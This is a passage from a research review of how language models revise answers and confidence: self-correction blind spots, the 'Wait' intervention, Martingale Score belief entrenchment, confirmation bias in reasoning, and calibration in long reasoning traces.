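| Movement after contrary advice ÷ ideal movement, answer hidden | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |

Hiding the answer made average confidence almost ideal only in the smallest of the three models. GPT-4o became underconfident, so its difference between visible and hidden answers, 0.29, was larger than that of either Gemma model. The last row of signed scores matters most for loops that show a model its answer together with a criticism. In that row, the biases nearly cancelled in Gemma 3 27B, but GPT-4o was still far too easily swayed, abandoning 83.8% of its visible answers when the adviser disagreed.

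Kumaran and colleagues could measure only the answers of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, because the service did not provide token probabilities. The model changed its first answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible, on 150 questions per condition. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model performed near chance on latitude questions, so the researchers gave it a division task instead. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, which suggests that it could not use the advice. The researchers did not analyze it further.

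The results extend somewhat beyond questions about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behavior on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its earlier answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behavior on multiple-choice school mathematics. In all of these tests, though, the language model chose from a list, and in the main test it could not write out working that might have exposed a mistake.

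### The same mistake under two names

The latitude experiment includes right and wrong first answers, but Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked only at wrong ones. He tested whether a model corrects a mistake more readily when someone else appears to have made it. In one version, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the same wrong answer was in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. For the question "What is 1 + 1?", the planted answer was 3.

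The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error written into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A score of 0 means the model corrects errors equally often in the user's message and in its own turn, and a score of 1 means it corrects only those in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own turn, so its blind-spot score was 1 − 0.427 / 0.997, or 57%. The average across 14 open-weight models without long reasoning traces was 64.5%.

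The blind spot score is a ratio, so it can be high even for a model that corrects very few errors anywhere. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18% of errors in the user's message and 2% in its own turn, which is a gap of 16 points but a blind spot of 89%.

The score also depends on planted errors, and Tsui says it does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Even when he put errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections might have come from trying the problem again, since the test had no comparison with fresh attempts.

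### Adding "Wait"

Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's turn and let the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The shares of errors corrected were:

| Questions | Error in model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
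| Harder problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start doing so on their own. Tsui attributes this to training data. In several common instruction-tuning sets, half or more of the examples contain no words that mark a correction, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. He trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning-model examples, almost none of them mathematical, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school mathematics, the share of errors in its own turn that it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

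Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. For a model with 90% accuracy, even a recovery rate of 79.6% would raise accuracy only if "Wait" made the model change fewer than about 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. The recovery rate on natural mistakes would probably be lower, which would lower that threshold. Tsui also did not measure confidence, so "Wait" might make a model surer of the answers it keeps. The effect of such words inside long reasoning traces is a separate question.

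Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce a mistake, and returned the text for the first model to finish. Llama 3.3 70B solved 43.1% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% without the mistake. In one case, the planted mistake set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, and Llama detected the conflict with the problem's rate of 1.2 as it continued. Small models did much worse. Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Many of the planted mistakes contradicted the wording of the problem, which probably made them easier to find than a model's natural mistakes.

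### A mathematical account that does not hold up

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state that grows or fades as the model writes. A number called the spectral radius, ρ, describes which of these happens, and the theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to restore correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds

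κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

For Llama-3-8B, the paper estimates ρ at 1.31, which makes the threshold negative, so any word would pass it. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, but its theory predicts a blind spot only in those cases. To reproduce the "Wait" result, it uses a ρ of 0.95, where its own theorem predicts no blind spot to correct. The proof is also inconsistent, because its calculation requires the effect to be smaller than the threshold and its conclusion requires it to be larger. The experiments on actual models are better evidence about the cause.

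### One effect or two

Both Kumaran's team and Tsui found that models treat text differently when it appears to be their own. Tsui's experiment on model activations is evidence that the two findings share a cause. He measured the average difference in activations between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's message, then subtracted that difference while the model was processing an error in its own turn. This raised the share of school mathematics errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, so part of the blind spot comes from the text being labelled as the model's own.

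Authorship probably does not account for the whole effect, because moving an error into the user's message also gives the model a new turn. In its own turn, the model has already stated an answer and is most likely to stop next. Tsui notes that his design cannot separate authorship from position in the conversation. "Wait" keeps the model from stopping, and it worked while hardly moving the activations along the authorship direction. In the latitude experiment, however, Gemma always received a new turn and an explicit chance to change its answer, and it still favored its own choice.

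Two effects probably overlap in the benchmark. Models give extra weight to answers labelled as theirs, and they often don't start checking an answer once they have given it. A revision loop asks for a check, so it should avoid much of the second problem, and the 64.5% figure likely overstates the blind spot in such a loop. Asking for a check does not reduce the extra weight models give to answers labelled as theirs. To separate the effects, researchers could plant an error in the model's turn, always follow it with a request to check, and vary only the stated author.

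### Consequences for revision loops

Seeing its own first answer can raise a model's confidence without new evidence. If the agent in the bridge example responded as Gemma did, seeing "1931" again would raise its confidence from 70% to about 91%, which is most of the rise to 95%. Only the part of the rise that also appears when the first answer is hidden could come from reconsidering the question.

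Developers can ask for confidence in a separate call that presents the answer as someone else's, or discard the earlier attempt, as some web agents do when they start over. Both methods remove the label that seems to cause the bias, but they don't guarantee good calibration. GPT-4o's confidence was too low on average when its answer was hidden.

Criticism carries the opposite risk. In many loops the critic is instructed to look for faults, so an objection may say little about whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a critic objects to 95% of wrong answers but also to 90% of right ones. An agent with 80% confidence should then respond to an objection by lowering it only to

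(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 = 0.79.

A model that reacts to criticism as Gemma reacted to a coin-toss adviser would lower its confidence much further and abandon many right answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy when its review prompt told it to find problems. To know how much weight an objection deserves, developers have to count how often the critic objects to answers already known to be right.

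## Testing whether belief changes can be predicted from the first belief

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far advice should have moved Gemma's confidence because they had invented the adviser and set its accuracy. Nobody can do that for an open question, such as whether a country will hold an early election. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker requirement, that a reasoner's current belief should not predict which way it will move next. This can be tested without knowing the right answer or how strong the evidence is.

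### Why a rational reasoner cannot expect to become surer

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and will read a committee's report on it tomorrow. The report will be favorable 80% of the time if the bill is going to pass and 30% of the time if it isn't. The probability of a favorable report is therefore 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60. By Bayes' rule, a favorable report would raise the forecast to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. Weighting these two forecasts by the probability of each report, the forecaster's expected belief tomorrow is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as today's.

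The same holds for any report. A forecaster who expected to be at 70% tomorrow would already have a reason to be at 70% today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If *p* is the current belief and *d* is the next change, the property is

*E*[*d* | *p*] = 0 for every value of *p*.

A long report will probably move the forecast more than a short one, so the size of the change can be predictable, but its direction cannot be.

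A reasoner calculates the expected change in her beliefs from her own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024), an economics paper, notes that a Bayesian with a mistaken model of the world still expects her beliefs not to drift, but an outsider who uses all the information correctly expects them to. So predictable drift may reflect a bad first estimate rather than bad updating.

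### The score and a worked example

He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes:

*d* = β + *M* × *p* + ε,

where β is a constant and ε is the part of the change that the line misses. The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. With bars for averages, it equals

*M* = Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

Here are five invented forecasts. Each belief is the probability of "yes", so a model that grows surer of "no" has a falling belief.

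| First belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.06 |

The first beliefs average 0.50 and the changes average zero. The numerator is 0.020 + 0.008 + 0 + 0.002 + 0.024 = 0.054 and the denominator is 0.40, so *M* is 0.135. A first belief ten points higher therefore goes with a change about 1.4 points further upward. If *M* were negative, higher first beliefs would go with changes further downward. He et al. read a positive *M* as entrenchment.

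The slope *M* leaves out the constant β, which matters for that reading. If every belief rose by ten percentage points, *M* would be zero even though the change was perfectly predictable. If a belief of 0.80 fell to 0.78 while one of 0.20 fell to 0.12, *M* would be +0.10, even though the model had become less sure of the "yes" it first put at 0.80.

### Six models and three kinds of question

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck et al. found in 2024 that language models violate the martingale property on synthetic data. He et al. applied the test to questions people argue about. Their forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and their value questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the model acted as an area chair at a machine-learning conference and decided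 whether to accept a submission, given its abstract and reviews.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 (Maverick and Scout) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1). Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself that held the opposite position. It had no system prompt, a system prompt with instructions to consider that it might be wrong, or one with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. There were 54 step-by-step settings and 54 debate settings.

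The researchers measured beliefs by having a judge model, GPT-4o by default, read the text and write down the probability of "yes" after each step. *M* was positive in 51 of the 54 step-by-step settings.

| | Step by step: average *M* | Significantly positive | Debate: average *M* | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
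| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

He et al. report a score of 0.086 for step-by-step paper review, but this matches the average of the scores' absolute values. The average with signs included is 0.057. They also conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but in paper review the debate scores were higher, though a debate speech and a reasoning step are different units.

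These slopes look small because they describe a single step. If beliefs drift away from 50% and the slope stays constant, each step multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 + *M*. Over ten steps, a belief of 60% would reach 64% with the average slope for forecasting and 77% with the average slope for r/ChangeMyView.

Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Across all settings, the average score was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. The prompt did lower the step-by-step average in forecasting, from 0.031 to 0.018, but not in paper review. Telling the models to argue only for their existing belief doubled the step-by-step forecasting average to 0.062, as intended, but it also produced the study's only three negative step-by-step scores, all in paper review.

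### Whose belief the judge measures

The judge's instructions may explain those negative scores. The judge, GPT-4o, has to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including a starting belief before the first step. If GPT-4o leans towards accepting a paper and the model argues only for rejection, the judge's belief starts high and falls, which lowers *M* no matter how firmly the model holds to its first belief. So for five of the six models, the score partly measures how their arguments change GPT-4o's belief.

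The judge also receives all the steps at once and assigns all the beliefs together. Because its input includes the conclusion, it may assign beliefs that move steadily towards it, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 for a "no". Those two sequences alone give an *M* of 0.6. A judge given one step at a time would avoid this problem.

Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains the results, but judges given the same instructions could share the same faults.

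### The link with accuracy

Settings with larger *M* had worse Brier scores. In step-by-step forecasting, the fitted line puts the Brier score just under 0.25 when *M* is zero and above 0.25 when *M* is 0.04. Always answering 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, so the forecasts were poor at both values of *M*. The results section extends the link to paper review, but according to the limitations section, the study does not demonstrate it there because acceptance decisions are noisy.

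He and colleagues found a correlation across settings, using statistical controls for model, prompt and type of question. This can't establish that entrenchment causes the errors, although they say they demonstrated it. For example, a prompt that forbids counterarguments may raise *M* and separately make the forecasts worse. They also used the absolute value of *M*, so the correlation is between errors and predictable change in either direction.

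Their plots show that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This seems to be only weak evidence against entrenchment, because they measured plain distance from the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. For example, if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, the average distance is 0.42. Raising every forecast to 90% cuts the distance to 0.34 but worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

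### Timid first beliefs

A positive *M* can also come from a model that starts out too cautious and then corrects itself. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found this kind of caution in a forecasting system built on language models. An event with a true probability of about 85% often got a forecast nearer 60%. They corrected for it with a fixed formula that pushes each forecast *p* away from 50%:

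log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = √3 × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This correction turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.30 into 0.19. It improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, using a multiplier taken from earlier work and not tuned on these questions. Yet it would rate poorly on *M*. Applying it to one forecast of 0.70 and one of 0.30 gives an *M* of 0.56, far above any value in the table.

Not all model forecasts are this cautious. Alur and colleagues were correcting the average of ten forecasts, and averaging itself pulls forecasts towards the middle. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tried the same type of correction on a GPT-5.1 forecaster, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But two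 Claude Sonnet models, told to forecast inside a fictional story, gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

The poor Brier scores in He and colleagues' high-*M* settings suggest that the drift there was mostly not a useful correction. Comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning within each setting would test this much better, because it would show whether the outward movement made the beliefs more accurate.

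### Noise and outside evidence

Random error in the measured beliefs has the opposite effect and pushes *M* down. If the judge happens to rate a first belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and this looks like a swing back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of the bias. For a perfectly rational reasoner whose beliefs have variance *V* and whose measurements have error variance σ², the expected score is

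*M* = −σ² / (*V* + σ²).

In their simulation, a rational reasoner scored −0.035 when it should have scored zero. An error of that size would hide an effect as large as the forecasting average. Because this error is negative, independent noise can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and the true slopes may be steeper.

Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using the belief from one step earlier, *p*ₜ₋₁, whose measurement error does not enter the next change:

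corrected *M* = Cov(*d*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁).

The correction brought the simulated reasoner's score to 0.002. Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. Their scores were negative at every step, which the researchers interpreted as overreaction to the data.

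A second test led to the same conclusion. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) showed that a rational reasoner's beliefs move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls, with movement measured as squared change. In the bill example, the expected movement is 0.60 × 0.20² + 0.40 × 0.30² = 0.06. Uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*), falls from 0.24 to an expected 0.18, a drop of 0.06 as well. The five models' beliefs moved more than this rule allows.

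The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues gave their models nothing new to read during the reasoning. They list the lack of a test with outside evidence as a limitation. The latitude experiment showed a similar difference. Gemma held on to its visible answer when no advice arrived, but moved too far when its answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed.

The other main limitation is the lack of a systematic study of models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, the only such model among the six, drifted significantly less than the others. Its step-by-step averages were 0.026 in forecasting and 0.051 on r/ChangeMyView.

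### How a first leaning shapes the written justification

The Martingale Score shows that beliefs drift but not how they drift. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined the reasoning text itself. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. They tested three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) on multiple-choice questions.

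They first measured which way a model leaned before it wrote anything, using the probability *P*ᵢ it gave to each option when it had to answer at once. The strength of the leaning came from the entropy of those probabilities,

entropy = −(1 / log *n*) × Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of options. The result is 1 when all options are equally likely and approaches 0 when one has nearly all the probability. With five options, a model that gives 0.96 to one and 0.01 to each of the rest has an entropy of 0.14.

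The model then wrote out its reasoning. Four larger models read this text and voted on which option it supported, so the researchers could separate that option from the model's final answer.

On everyday-knowledge questions, a strong initial leaning toward one option made Mistral-7B's reasoning shorter and more likely to end up supporting that option. The reasoning also spent more words explaining the favored option and fewer on why the others were wrong. Some of this is harmless, since a model needs less reasoning when it can already answer correctly. But reasoning also seldom corrected the model when it started out confidently wrong, which is worrying.

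The model's initial leaning also seemed to affect how it used its reasoning. When the leaning was strong, the clarity and relevance of the reasoning were less related to how much it raised the probability of the answer it supported. This is partly because an option that starts at 0.96 can rise by at most 0.04, however good the reasoning is.

Swapping reasoning between models avoids this problem. Wan, Jia and Li gave one model reasoning written by another. They chose questions where the reasoning supported a different option from the receiving model's first choice and was sufficient to reach that option without the question. The table shows how often the receiving model followed the reasoning.

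| Writer and reader | Questions | Strong leaning | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to OLMo2-7B | Everyday knowledge | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| OLMo2-7B to Mistral-7B | Everyday knowledge | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B to OLMo2-7B | Social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| OLMo2-7B to Mistral-7B | Social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Contrary reasoning changed the answer less often when the model's prior leaning was stronger. A rational reader would behave similarly, because a firm belief should take more evidence to overturn and some of the borrowed reasoning was presumably wrong. The swap therefore shows that a prior leaning affects how a model uses an argument, but not that the effect is too large.

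This is still the most direct evidence of self-justification in these studies, because it measures the model's leaning before the model writes its justification. It covers only one round of reasoning in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. If larger agents behave the same way, rereading a first attempt is a weak way to check it. In the bridge example, an agent that leaned towards 1931 from the start may have written notes that focus on the evidence for 1931 and leave out the rest. Rereading those notes would make 1931 look better supported than the search results warrant, so returning to the search results would be a stronger check.

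Recognizing contrary evidence may not be enough to change a model's answer. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new information can weaken an earlier conclusion, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models answered that the conclusion still followed even though, in the same turn, they correctly labelled a new fact as weakening it. Turning on extended thinking in Qwen3-32B suppressed the bias.

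## Reflection inside long reasoning traces

DeepSeek R1, which drifted least in the Martingale Score tests, is a reasoning model, trained to write a long trace before answering. In such a trace, the model often reaches an answer, writes a phrase like "Wait, let me double-check", and goes over the problem again. The revision loop then takes place within one continuous text, without a harness or second prompt to start it.

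Two studies of reflection inside reasoning traces seem to contradict each other. One found that reconsidering makes a reasoning model's confidence more accurate, while the other found that it rarely changes the answer.

### Confidence over the course of a trace

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used two sets of short factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, each with 1,000 questions. Every model had to solve the question, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten confidence classes. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 pairings of model and question set.

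On TriviaQA, one of the factual sets, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same base model but was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had an ECE of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%), so better answers don't explain the difference. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, which suggests that the lower ECE came mostly from an overall confidence level closer to the model's accuracy, with only a slight improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

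The full results are a little weaker than the headline count of 33 suggests. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are different models, yet their scores match to three decimals on all six question sets, so one row is probably a copying error. R1-Distill also had a higher ECE than its ordinary counterpart on one mathematics set (0.105 against 0.094), which the count does not reflect.

The response format also mattered. When the models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing a class, the reasoning models had higher ECE in three of four pairs on NonambigQA, the second factual set, though their AUROC was still higher in all four.

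To see when the improvement happened, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each cut they added the marker that ends the model's thinking and the word "Answer:" to make the model give an answer and a confidence class. They used the factual questions because accuracy on them changes little when reasoning stops early. In the reasoning models, calibration improved steadily over the trace on most measures. Ordinary models mostly showed no trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

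The model rates an actual answer at every cut, so the test does not mix forecasts with judgments of finished answers. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different quantities.

The researchers next had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces, then asked R1-Distill for an answer and confidence based on the edited version. One edit deleted hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another deleted backtracking and alternatives and kept only the steps that supported the final answer.

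| Trace given to R1-Distill, TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Deleting the alternatives did not change accuracy but made ECE slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. Explicitly reasoning about confidence contributed much less. Without the hedges, the model became overconfident, but the two confidence classes it used almost exclusively, 95% and 65%, separated right answers from wrong ones rather well.

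The edit removes both the evidence against an answer and the search for that evidence, so their effects can't be separated. Any reader would be more confident after reading a one-sided case. Still, the result supports the earlier concern about agents that reread one-sided notes.

Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three of R1-Distill's traces as examples. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091, while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. The comparison prompt had no worked examples, so some of the gain may come from having any examples at all. Three examples of ordinary, linear reasoning would have been a better control.

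Longer reasoning alone did not consistently improve calibration when the researchers added "Wait" to the end of finished traces and made the reasoning models continue.

### Checks that rarely change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems.

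A separate language model read each trace line by line and marked every line that offered a candidate answer. It only had to recognize which quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. People who checked 426 of these candidates agreed with 94% of them. A program then graded every candidate. The text between two successive candidates counted as one reflection, so each reflection could be sorted by whether each of the answers before and after it was right.

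More than 90% of reflections left the previous answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking should be more useful.

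The 2% figure understates how often reflection corrects wrong answers, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. In another experiment in the same work, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. The reflections had been removing about a fifth of the errors while using about 30% of the tokens. That extra computation may not be worthwhile for a chatbot, but it may be for an agent whose mistakes have serious consequences.

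They also tested what models learn from reflections. They cut successful traces after the first through sixth candidate answers, then trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflections for only 0.3. However, the training traces had correct answers at every cut, so they contained few corrections for the models to learn from.

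A second set of training data did include corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that corrected a mistake and one that only confirmed a right answer, and they varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no clear pattern. Whatever the share, reflecting on a wrong answer after training led to a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points but raised the contribution of its reflections by only 0.1 points.

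Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, targeted reflections that restate or approve what the model has just written, usually after a correct step. To find these reflections, the researchers split traces into steps and had a larger model classify each one, with 80.6% accuracy against the researchers' own labels.

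The model gave the opening "Wait" a lower probability in self-affirming reflections than in others, and if the software picked another word, the model often finished the problem without reflecting. Liu, Shen and colleagues therefore blocked "Wait" whenever its probability was below a threshold. This shortened traces by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models with almost no change in accuracy.

These results all come from mathematics, where a program can grade every candidate answer. Reflection may work less well on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychology test and to revise the ones that failed. In the 120 cases where the researchers could categorize the original failure, the revision repeated the same kind of failure 97 times. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the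 others.

### How a check can help without changing the answer

Both results can be true because Kang and colleagues measured answers, while Yoon and colleagues measured confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and assigns 85% confidence to each answer when it first proposes it. It then checks all 100 answers and changes none.

A useful check might find support for 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and raise the model's confidence in them to 90%. It might also find problems with the other 30 answers, 10 of which are right, and lower confidence in those to 50%. A check that only affirms the model's answers would raise confidence in all 100 to 95%.

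| | First candidate | After a useful check | After a self-affirming check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Both checks would count as 100% confirmatory by the standard of *First Try Matters*. Only the confidence scores distinguish them, and AUROC does so most directly because it doesn't change if confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers. R1-Distill's AUROC rose from 0.689 without a reasoning trace to 0.782 with the full trace, while accuracy rose three points. This is good evidence against pure self-affirmation, at least on trivia.

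It is less clear that the same passages are responsible. Kang and colleagues counted only what comes after the first candidate answer, whereas the edit that removed alternatives also covered the reasoning before it. Most of the useful doubt in a trace may come before any candidate answer. The studies also used different tasks, trivia in one and competition mathematics in the other. A direct test would cut traces at every candidate answer, ask the model for its confidence there, and compare how confidence changes for right and wrong candidates. The two papers provide the tools for this test, but neither combines them.

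Until someone does, it seems risky to assume that confirmations are waste. Both attempts to shorten traces measured accuracy and length but not calibration. A developer who removes self-affirming reflections might preserve accuracy but make the model's confidence less informative.

There is also evidence that reflection makes errors worse. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied traces about internet protocol standards. Traces that ended in false answers averaged 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in traces that ended in correct ones, and had more than twice as many phrases like "but wait". Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces false claims and raises the model's confidence in them.

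Models may hesitate more when they don't know the answer, which would explain the counts at least as well. In that case the hesitation is a symptom of the error and could even help calibration, because it marks the answers that deserve less confidence. Another result from the same work is harder to explain this way. When the researchers edited the traces to remove the false claims, the final answer became right in only 22.5% of cases, so the reflections usually did not let the model recover.

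### Reflections that start from a hunch

If models check easy problems more than hard ones, something other than difficulty must trigger many of the checks. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) proposes that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, without writing it down, and keeps checking when its reasoning arrives at a different answer.

They measured this guess by making the model answer immediately, 64 times per question with varied prompts, and compared those answers with its answer after reasoning. Across three models, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guess and the reasoned answer differed most. In a more detailed breakdown, the models took about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer in both halves, so the extra length came from checking afterwards rather than from harder problems.

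Two interventions support a causal link. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the context once the model reached an answer, leaving only its reasoning. This cut the text after the first answer by 31% to 53%. Accuracy stayed within about half a point on the letter-counting tasks and rose on the harder ones, although the largest rise, from 36.7% to 46.7%, was a difference of three problems out of thirty.

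In the second, they trained the model on statements that gave a wrong answer to a letter-counting question. Its traces grew from 356 to 455 tokens and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with a control trained on wrong statements about other words. Training on the right answer shortened the traces and raised accuracy.

This makes it less clear which answer counts as the first. The model reaches its first written candidate through reasoning, but an earlier, unwritten guess can still bias it against that candidate. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model sometimes reverts to the guess, so a reflection that looks like healthy doubt may be a return to that guess.

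How informative such doubt is should depend on how accurate the hunches are. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 69.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning, so a conflict between hunch and reasoning there is a reason to doubt the answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, where the three models' immediate answers were right between 0% and 3.3% of the time, such a conflict is not. This might be one reason slow thinking improves calibration on trivia, but that is a guess, since Dang and colleagues measured length and accuracy but not confidence.

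### More reasoning effort

Some developers let users choose how much a model reasons, so the same model can be tested at different levels of effort. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five question sets and asked them to state their confidence. Averaged over both models and all the question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, although they report in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

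The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning led to better answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which the models scored below 40%, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. When a model never learned a fact such as a date, more reasoning can't supply it and can instead produce a longer argument for a wrong answer.

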